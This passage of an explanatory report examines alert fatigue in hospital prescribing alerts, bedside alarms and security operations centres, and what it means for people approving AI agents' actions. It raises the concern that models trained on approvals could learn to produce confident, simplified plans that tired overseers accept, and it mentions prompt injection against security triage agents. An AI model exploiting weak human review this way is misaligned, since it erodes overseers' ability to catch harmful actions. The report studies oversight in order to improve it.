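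Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." As an agent does more of the work, its user practises less, knows less about the state of the task and relies more on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. They also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, the models could learn to produce confident, simplified plans that tired people accept. Such plans would make careful review even harder.

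Little of their evidence concerns agents. What there is comes mainly from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, a workshop study of software engineers, a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These sources suggest that people find supervising agents dull and feel distant from the code they review, but they do not measure whether people's skills have declined.

Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence of decline from other tools. They cite studies of endoscopists who had worked with AI and of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a doctor's account of giving up AI note-taking, and older experiments on automation. In the AI examples, the software did part of the person's own work, so they are evidence that using AI can erode skill. Extending this to people who approve an agent's actions is an inference, but a plausible one, since a developer who approves an agent's code has often stopped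 writing that code themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while keeping track of a plan in progress. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that it will fail. A direct test would measure how well people find an agent's mistakes before and after months of supervising it, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

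Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools and explanations would solve the problem. But people need skill to judge an explanation, and a wrong explanation can increase their trust. Someone who no longer knows how a team organises its branches could be well rested, read every word of a redesigned approval prompt and still not know whether it is safe to delete a branch. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

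## What did hospitals learn from alerts that clinicians override?

For more than two decades, hospital researchers have counted the warnings that clinicians dismiss. In some studies, they also checked patients' records to see whether the clinicians were right. The clinicians often were, so the number of dismissals is a poor measure of carelessness. But some dismissals harmed patients, and attempts to prevent such dismissals have had mixed results.

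### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If the order matches a rule, the software halts it and shows an alert. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert, usually by picking a reason from a list.

The rules that trigger drug allergy alerts are deliberately broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. The hospital's software warns doctors about drugs on a patient's allergy list and about related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. That year it produced 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

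Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after somebody recorded the allergy. Many of the recorded reactions were mild, such as itching or nausea. A doctor who knew that a patient had taken the drug without trouble would have good reason to override the alert.

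### How often were the overrides right?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, assessed the overrides using guidelines, the patient's chart and the clinician's stated reason, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

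The type of alert made a large difference, though studies of the same type also disagreed with one another.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |

Two of the reviewed studies show that the override rate is misleading by itself, because a higher rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 91.9% of drug interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 82% of those overrides appropriate. Among outpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 60.2% of alerts, but reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. So for every 100 alerts, the intensive care staff made about 17 inappropriate overrides and the outpatient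 clinicians made about 53, though the two teams of reviewers may have used different standards.

Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

An appropriate override also doesn't prove that anyone read the alert, since a doctor who dismisses every alert will also dismiss the ones that are wrong. Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. They overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. They may have been clicking by reflex, or the alerts about severe reactions may have been nearly as irrelevant as the rest. Masud and colleagues did not have reviewers judge the individual overrides, so their data can't show which explanation is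 right.

### Overload or wearing out?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation to a particular alert, much like the habituation that Vance and colleagues found with security warnings. A hospital should remove useless alerts if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

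In one study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, between January 2010 and June 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was five percentage points higher.

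If the first of these relationships is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they see three per visit. They would accept 14% if they saw four and 9.8% if they saw five, so the number they accept per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then to 0.49. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, which is about where this decline would begin.

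Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted about the same share of reminders as the others. These are crude measures of workload, because a yearly total does not show how rushed a clinician was on a particular afternoon, and the study had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. The researchers attributed that decline to the season, since patients who came in later were more likely to already be vaccinated.

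The drug alerts were harder to analyse because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time.

### Is "fatigue" the right word?

The clinicians studied by Ancker and colleagues behaved more like people who had learned which warnings were worth their time than like the tired people the word "fatigue" suggests. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. If that explains the overrides, much of alert fatigue is closer to reasonable inattention than to exhaustion.

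Desensitisation is still a plausible explanation, though. Ancker and colleagues tracked only six new reminders, and the clinicians already had more than 90 others in use. They may have become desensitised before the new ones arrived, and Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite a study by Embi and Leonard of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

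The evidence for overload also has gaps. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians but did not experimentally change how many reminders they received. Clinicians who saw more reminders may have had more complicated patients, for whom a standard recommendation was less suitable. The researchers adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but that can't capture every difference between patients. They also cite earlier work that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

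Interviews suggest that the term "alert fatigue" covers several different experiences. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some failed to notice alerts, some dismissed familiar ones after recognising the title or colour, and others found reading and interpreting them tiring. Many who quickly dismissed familiar alerts thought they were doing so effectively and did not feel fatigued.

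Some of the doctors also found alerts useful even when they overrode them, because the alerts had made them think. A few became more careful after making an error or changing roles, then went back to clicking automatically. The sample is small and people judge their own attention imperfectly, but this relapse looks more like desensitisation than a considered judgement about which alerts matter.

### Alarms at the bedside

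Hospital monitors produce far more warnings. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 beds in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent text messages, but staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day.

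Nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Because an accurate alarm may still require no action, later researchers often sort alarms into actionable and non-actionable ones.

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 820 alarms per intensive care patient per day and reports that the number of clinical alarms has continued to grow.

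Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether useless alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come and look. They then counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. These are the average response times from their statistical model:

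| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Nurses took roughly two to three times as long to respond in the group with the most earlier alarms as in the group with the fewest. The increase from the middle group to the top group could be due to chance. The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were, so it does not establish that the earlier alarms caused the delay.

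Slower responses may not have been worse decisions, since only 12.9% of the intensive care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms were actionable. In a later study of 38 nurses and 100 patients at the same hospital, nurses took seven minutes to respond on average, but reached the patient in under a minute when the alarm was actionable. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, this suggests that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. The evidence is thin, because only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, which is closer to fatigue in the ordinary sense.

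Nurses can make such predictions because they have information besides the alarm. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten newborns in intensive care. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was present, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. In a questionnaire, the nurses said they checked their handheld devices and considered the baby's background before deciding whether to go. Waiting a little also helped, since half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded while no nurse was in the room ended within ten seconds.

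Some missed alarms were fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, wrote in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) that the US Food and Drug Administration had received reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Industry experts considered this an undercount. The figure also covers deaths involving alarms that were missing, badly set or too quiet to hear, so it doesn't measure deaths from alarm fatigue alone.

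The Joint Commission's own database held 98 alarm-related events from a later period, 80 of them fatal. In 36 of the 98, somebody had inappropriately turned an alarm off. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor overall. Reporting was mostly voluntary, so these figures don't measure how often such events happen, but they show that staff sometimes respond to too many alarms by disabling them.

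### An overdose that passed three people

In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into a children's hospital in San Francisco for a routine bowel examination. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) gives the opening of an account of his case by Robert Wachter, a physician at the university affiliated with the hospital. Garcia had a rare genetic disease that caused frequent infections, and his doctor meant to order one tablet of an antibiotic he took regularly.

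An order-entry error turned one tablet into 38½. The software warned about the dose, but the doctor confirmed the order and a pharmacist processed it. A robot then packed the tablets, and a nurse gave them to Garcia. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), all three went past the alerts and saw what they expected to see. Hours later Garcia had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

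In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Wachter recalls later asking the nurse what she had been thinking. She told him she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", and then began to cry. She had found an innocent explanation for the number of pills, which should have been an obvious warning.

The mistake was easier to miss because the software's alerts did not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one. A dose nearly 39 times too large produced a warning much like those that staff dismissed all day. The hospital had also decided not to set maximum-dose limits that would have made such a dose impossible to select, as Wachter explains in a passage quoted by Slackfeed (2015).

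The three reviewers probably provided less protection than it seemed, because each approval gave the next person a reason to believe the dose was correct. The pharmacist received an order that a doctor had confirmed, and the nurse received tablets that a pharmacist had processed. The writer Nicholas Carr points out on his blog, Rough Type, that the robot also replaced a person who might have objected to counting out so many tablets.

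### What happened when hospitals changed the alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove alerts that rarely matter. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study at a children's hospital, where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward.

That improvement could have occurred without pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 500 that they always override. They would now override 430 of the remaining 500, so the override rate would fall from 93% to 86% even though they responded to those alerts as before. The removal would still spare them 500 interruptions. To find out whether their attention improved, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

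In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants respond to alarms in a simulated ward while doing other work. Half of them faced 18 alarms, ten of which needed no action. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven of those ten. The group with fewer alarms dealt with 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the other group, and handled 2.6% of those incorrectly, compared with 9.5%.

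These results favour removing useless alarms, but the shares include those alarms, so staff in the first group may have ignored mostly useless ones. The drop in errors is more convincing, since people also made fewer mistakes with the alarms they did answer.

Masud and colleagues think their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts by checking whether the patient has taken the drug before. They have not tested this. A test would need to count allergic reactions as well as alerts, because the hospital would be assuming that earlier doses had caused no reaction.

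A hospital can also warn clinicians without stopping them. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) studied a red outline that appeared on the order screen around any test already ordered during that visit. Clinicians saw the outline before they chose the test, and they had no pop-up to close. Accidental repeat orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans. Accidental repeat orders for drugs were already rare and did not clearly change. The study had no comparison hospital, but its statistical model accounted for existing trends and how busy the department was.

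Some hospitals instead made alerts harder to dismiss. Horng and colleagues describe a randomised trial from 2006 of an alert against ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that Garcia had taken. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians could hardly get past the alert, and the odds that they ordered the two drugs together were 88% lower than without it.

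But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients, and the research ethics board considered this harmful enough to end the trial early. The drug combination is usually a mistake, but patients sometimes needed it, and the alert was almost impossible to override, so it delayed those orders too.

A hard stop caused less trouble where a delay did little harm. Horng and colleagues also describe a hospital that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless the doctor telephoned the laboratory. Doctors called for only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. The low override rate does not prove that the blocked orders were mistakes, because some doctors may have given up on a test they had good reason to repeat.

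### From hospital alerts to approval prompts

An approval rate for AI agents is as ambiguous as an override rate for doctors, but a company could address the ambiguity as hospitals did. It could give independent reviewers a sample of the actions its users approved, along with the full history of each task, and ask which actions the users should have refused. This would show whether the approvals were right. To find out whether users had read the prompts, the company would also need cases where a careful reader would refuse.

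The findings on repetition probably apply to agents too. If a user has allowed a command several times, another identical prompt will probably get the same answer. But reusing an earlier approval is riskier for an agent's command than for a prescription. A patient who tolerated a drug last month will usually tolerate it again, but a command that deleted a temporary folder yesterday could delete a customer's files today if the agent runs it somewhere else.

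Approval prompts generally carry less information than prescribing alerts. An alert names a possible problem that a rule has found, while an approval prompt can appear when nothing looks wrong. If doctors override 98.9% of warnings about specific allergies, there is little reason to expect closer attention to prompts that contain no specific warning.

Another difference is that a patient may get worse when nobody answers a bedside alarm, while an unanswered approval prompt usually only delays the agent's work. The danger with prompts is careless approval, which is closer to overriding a prescribing alert. But a pharmacist and a nurse normally handle a prescription before the patient takes the drug, and either can still stop a mistake (although neither did in Garcia's case), whereas an agent's command can run as soon as the user approves it.

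The warfarin trial is a warning against solving this by making every prompt hard to pass. Requiring a second approval before an agent deletes a database may be worth the delay if the deletion isn't urgent. The same rule could do harm if it delayed an agent from shutting down a compromised server while an attacker was copying data from it.

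## What did security teams learn from alert queues they could not clear?

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Like nurses with bedside monitors, its analysts get more alerts than they can check, but their queue is longer and attackers try to avoid triggering alerts. These centres have therefore had to decide which alerts a person will never see and which responses software may carry out alone. Companies that deploy AI agents face the same two decisions about approval prompts.

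### From detection tool to investigator

Some organisations run their own centre and others hire an outside company. Either way, detection tools raise an alert when something matches a rule, such as a file that resembles known malware or a machine that tries thousands of passwords. A central system collects the alerts, combines those that seem related and ranks them.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. First-line analysts triage alerts, deciding whether each one deserves an investigation. A second tier investigates incidents and escalates them, and a third does forensic work and hunts for threats.

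For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in Britain. When an alert came in, analysts searched other records to find out whether the activity was still going on and what else had been running on the machine. Most centres also had a playbook, a written procedure for handling each kind of alert.

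The person who recognises an attack can't always stop it. A lead analyst at an outside monitoring company told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications on the customers' networks.

### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a centre monitors a million events, and one in 10,000 is an attack. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. It therefore catches 99 of the 100 attacks, but also raises 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless events. An analyst who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. If each alert took ten minutes to check, the centre would spend 17 hours for every attack it found.

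The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

The table applies it to four detectors, with the same million events.

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
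| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, while catching every attack barely changes it. Even so, the share reaches half only when the false alarm rate is as low as the base rate of attacks. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem, and two decades later they still consider it a primary cause of alert fatigue.

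An agent that asks about every action has no detector, so the share of its prompts that involve harmful actions is the base rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 2 harmful ones, a detector as good as the first one in the table would send about 12 actions to a person, and one in six would be harmful. That share is higher than in the security example because harmful actions were 20 times as common as attacks were there.

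### True alerts that don't matter

Real queues can be worse than the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed alerts from the network monitor at a US supercomputing centre with nine security staff and more than 17,000 users. The monitor produced 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, about 25,000 a day.

| What set off the alert | Share of alerts |
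|---|---|
| An attack that succeeded | 0.01% |
| An attack that failed | 27% |
| Something real but harmless | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The first row amounts to 1,114 alerts, or about one in 13,000. They came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them.

An analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues used the term "benign triggers" for alerts that correctly match a rule but come from activity the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, one common rule reliably detects outdated versions of the programming language Java, which many companies keep because older systems depend on them. A false alarm, by contrast, goes off when no security event has taken place.

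The distinction helps explain why analysts in earlier research did not see false positives as a significant problem, even though outsiders assumed they were overwhelmed by them. One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alarms were false positives and that "we still have to look at them". The researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers, so the figure did not measure how badly the tools performed.

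Recognising benign triggers requires knowledge of the organisation, so a more accurate detector would not remove them. Analysts in the interviews had investigated heavy traffic between a customer and another company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Others had wondered why a client's network went quiet on Fridays until they realised that the client kept a different working week. In one centre, a surge of odd traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

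Approval prompts have the same difficulty, because nobody can tell overreach from a wanted action without knowing what the user meant.

### How much goes unread?

After automatic blocking, the supercomputing centre still had about 13,764 alerts a day that might need a person. If all nine staff had spent eight hours every day on these alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. That is enough time to answer a simple approval prompt but not to search a machine's history.

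Industry-wide figures are rough and come mainly from companies that sell security products. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* cites a 2026 survey by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 42% of alerts were never investigated. The same survey put false positives at 46% of alerts, according to Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained*. That is far below the 99% the analyst gave, perhaps because respondents did not count benign triggers as false.

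Unread alerts are a sign of overload rather than careless reading. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by the false positive rate, the share of alerts that get no decision, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Their evidence for the fall in accuracy comes from analysts' own impressions and practitioner reports, so it is weaker than the evidence that queues are too long. Accuracy probably does fall, though, because rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for.

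Incentives also distort triage. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at outside monitoring companies instead passed on a great many alerts because they feared fines or looking incompetent if they missed something, and their customers then had to review those alerts.

### The Target breach

In late 2013 attackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The staff wrote it before Target had finished its own investigation.

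The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the checkout terminals to copy card data as customers paid. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of the company's servers.

On 30 November the attackers installed a second kind of malware to send the stolen data out of the network. Target's detection system, from FireEye, raised an urgent alert. The attackers updated their malware around midnight on 2 December, and the system raised more alerts. It also identified the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data.

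According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. The data theft began on 2 December and continued for about two weeks. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

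There is little evidence that this was a case of alert fatigue, although people often describe it as one. The Senate staff suggest only that Target's team could have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and they do not say how many alerts Target received.

The known facts fit a failure of authority and procedure better than a lapse of attention. The first team noticed the alert and passed it on, so it was not lost in the first queue. The second team had two days before any data left, and more alerts followed with each update, so a single lapse does not fully explain its silence. Somebody needed a clear duty to answer an urgent escalation by a deadline, and the authority to take a server offline if no answer came.

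False alarms may still have done damage earlier. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most centres avoid automatic responses because they distrust their tools and fear disrupting the business. If Target's staff turned off automatic deletion for those reasons, years of false alarms had left the company dependent on a person to respond. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", gave that person little help.

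By the time FireEye's first alert arrived, the attackers had got in with the contractor's stolen login, moved from a billing system to the checkout terminals, and infected them. But the card data was still inside the company, so a quick response could have stopped it from leaving.

### Fewer alerts, or better sorted ones

*Alert fatigue in security operations centres*, a 2025 survey by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys*, organises the research by how people and software share the work. Ndichu and colleagues explain that, in this scheme, automation runs without a person, augmentation gives the analyst more information but leaves the decision to them, and collaboration means the analyst and the software adapt to each other. When they sorted 87 studies this way, they found many on automation and augmentation but hardly any on collaboration.

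The simplest remedy is to rewrite the rules that cause the noise. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism of machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, which sort a flood of poor alerts after the rules have produced it. However, analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that rule writers often keep rules loose to catch new variants of an attack, and a tighter rule may miss some. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, but the security centre felt it could not turn the rule off.

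Another approach is to group alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes a method in which each alert adds to a risk score instead of going straight to an analyst. Expert-written rules combine the scores, and a person gets a single alert only when the combined activity looks dangerous. One centre reported that its false positive rate fell from 78% to 48% after it adopted this method, and another reported 80% fewer alerts. These are the centres' own figures, and Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial products.

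There is better evidence for DeepCASE, a 2022 research system that groups alerts from similar circumstances so that an analyst can judge a whole cluster at once. On data from a real company, it cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk of an alert less than 0.001% of the time. An attacker who understood the system could in theory insert events to make an attack resemble a harmless cluster.

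Grouping alerts can also lose evidence. The supercomputing centre's monitor merged alerts about scanning, in which an attacker probes many machines for weaknesses, without keeping the list of machines. Only 52% of the alerts identified a victim until Yang and colleagues used other records to identify more victims.

### Closing alerts without a person

A filter that closes alerts automatically saves the most time but carries the most risk, because nobody looks at what it closes. Ndichu and colleagues report that designers typically try to close as many alerts as they can while dismissing fewer than 2% of the real attacks. In a 2021 study at one company, a filter did far better than that on the most critical class of alerts, recognising 99.6% of them with a false positive rate of 0.001%.

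Measuring such a filter takes more than one number. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) pairs the share of attacks that the system wrongly dismisses with the share of alerts it sends to an analyst. A filter that dismissed everything would score perfectly on the second measure but miss every attack. In the worked example above, it would dismiss all 10,098 alerts and still be 99% accurate.

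Some systems learn which alerts to close from analysts' past decisions. One of them, AACT, closes alerts like those analysts have dismissed and escalates the critical ones. *CORTEX* (2025) lists AACT among systems that have reduced workloads while missing few attacks.

The quality of a system that learns to triage alarms by copying analysts depends on the decisions it copies. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own queue. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. A system that imitated them perfectly would repeat their mistakes in the other 17%, and their stated reasons would be a poor guide to what it had learned. The same problems apply to an automated reviewer trained on a company's users'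 past approvals.

A filter also cannot recover an attack that never raised an alert. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 with the network monitor's records. The monitor led the centre to seven of them. Users, administrators or other tools found the other four. In most of those four, the attackers had logged in with a real user's account and behaved quietly.

### AI agents join the queue

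Language models can do part of the investigation as well as the sorting. An agent looks up the history of the user and the machine, runs a suspicious file in a sandbox, compares the results with known threats and writes a report. CORTEX splits this work among several agents modelled on the roles of human analysts. Other products also respond to the alert. Depending on the software's confidence level, they close it, escalate it or contain the threat themselves, for instance by cutting an infected machine off from the network.

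Most of the measured benefits come from assistants that leave the decision to a person. Ndichu and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. Analysts who had the assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft was testing its own product, and participants knew whether they had it.

A ten-month field study at one organisation followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest share of queries, 31%, were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about drafting and editing text. Analysts used the model more to make sense of what they saw than to make high-stakes decisions.

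Ndichu and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. Their conclusion reflects missing tests as much as weak models. Both studies used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the benchmarks in the survey did not directly measure how accurately a model triages real alerts, and few studies took place in working security operations centres.

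Attackers can also target the agent with prompt injection, because they write some of what it reads, such as emails and file names. A filter that only counts password attempts doesn't have this weakness. Ndichu and colleagues list safeguards including requiring the agent to cite evidence, having other agents check its work, and mandatory human review.

### Blocking a stranger, unplugging a server

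In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that software alone could not handle detection and early analysis. How far responses can be automated seems to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The supercomputing centre is one example of where a team set that limit.

From 2020 the centre let software block outside internet addresses in real time when the alerts they triggered matched certain rules. The software handled 44.9% of all alerts. About two fifths of the alerts it acted on were benign triggers, including some from security companies scanning the network legitimately. The centre could presumably accept that many mistakes because a wrongly blocked outsider loses access temporarily and someone can lift the block.

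A person had to decide whether to take one of the centre's own servers offline. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. Two minutes later the server began scanning outside machines, and the first alert went off. The software automatically blocked the attacker's attempts to probe other machines inside the centre.

The compromised server stayed online until an analyst recognised the attack and cut it off at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. By then it had made 1,069 attempts to log in to other organisations' websites and thousands more to guess passwords. The centre is staffed around the clock, but by fewer people at night, and across two decades of attacks its staff made most of their discoveries during working hours.

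Automatic disconnection would have ended the attack within minutes. The same rule could also have disconnected a researcher's server during legitimate work, and nearly half of the centre's alerts were benign triggers. After Yang and colleagues analysed the case, the centre added a narrower rule that automatically blocks the kind of login attempt the server had made.

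## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks?

In experiments that presented people with unwanted or dangerous actions, they refused about 14% in one study and about 60% in another. In a third, the best prompt design raised the refusal rate to 76%. Approval rates from real use are quoted more often than any of these results, but they provide very little evidence of how many dangerous actions people catch.

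### What an approval rate can show

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in August 2026. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous actions. Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts, 20 of which are for harmful actions, and refuse 300. Their approval rate is 97% whether those 300 refusals include all 20 harmful actions or none.

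| Harmful actions refused, of 20 | Harmless actions refused, of 9,980 | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 280 | 100% | 2.8% | 97% |
| 10 | 290 | 50% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

An approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, because people cannot refuse more harmful actions than they refuse in total:

Catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) ÷ base rate

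If 10% of prompts were for harmful actions and users refused 3% of all prompts, they could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If 3% or fewer were for harmful actions, the approval rate is consistent with users catching any share of them, from none to all.

The rise in the approval rate from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026 is also hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half, which could be because users became less careful or because newer models proposed fewer objectionable commands. Standing rules that let some commands run without asking should have lowered the approval rate, if anything, because they remove prompts that people would have approved anyway.

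Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. This shows that users are willing to say no to the agent. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than prompts, because a plan covers many actions and users can reject it over a single step. Someone who objected to a random 3% of steps would reject about 39% of 16-step plans. People also reject plans because they want something done differently, which has little to do with danger.

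### One dangerous command in a coding session

Researchers can measure a catch rate only with actions they already know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being studied.

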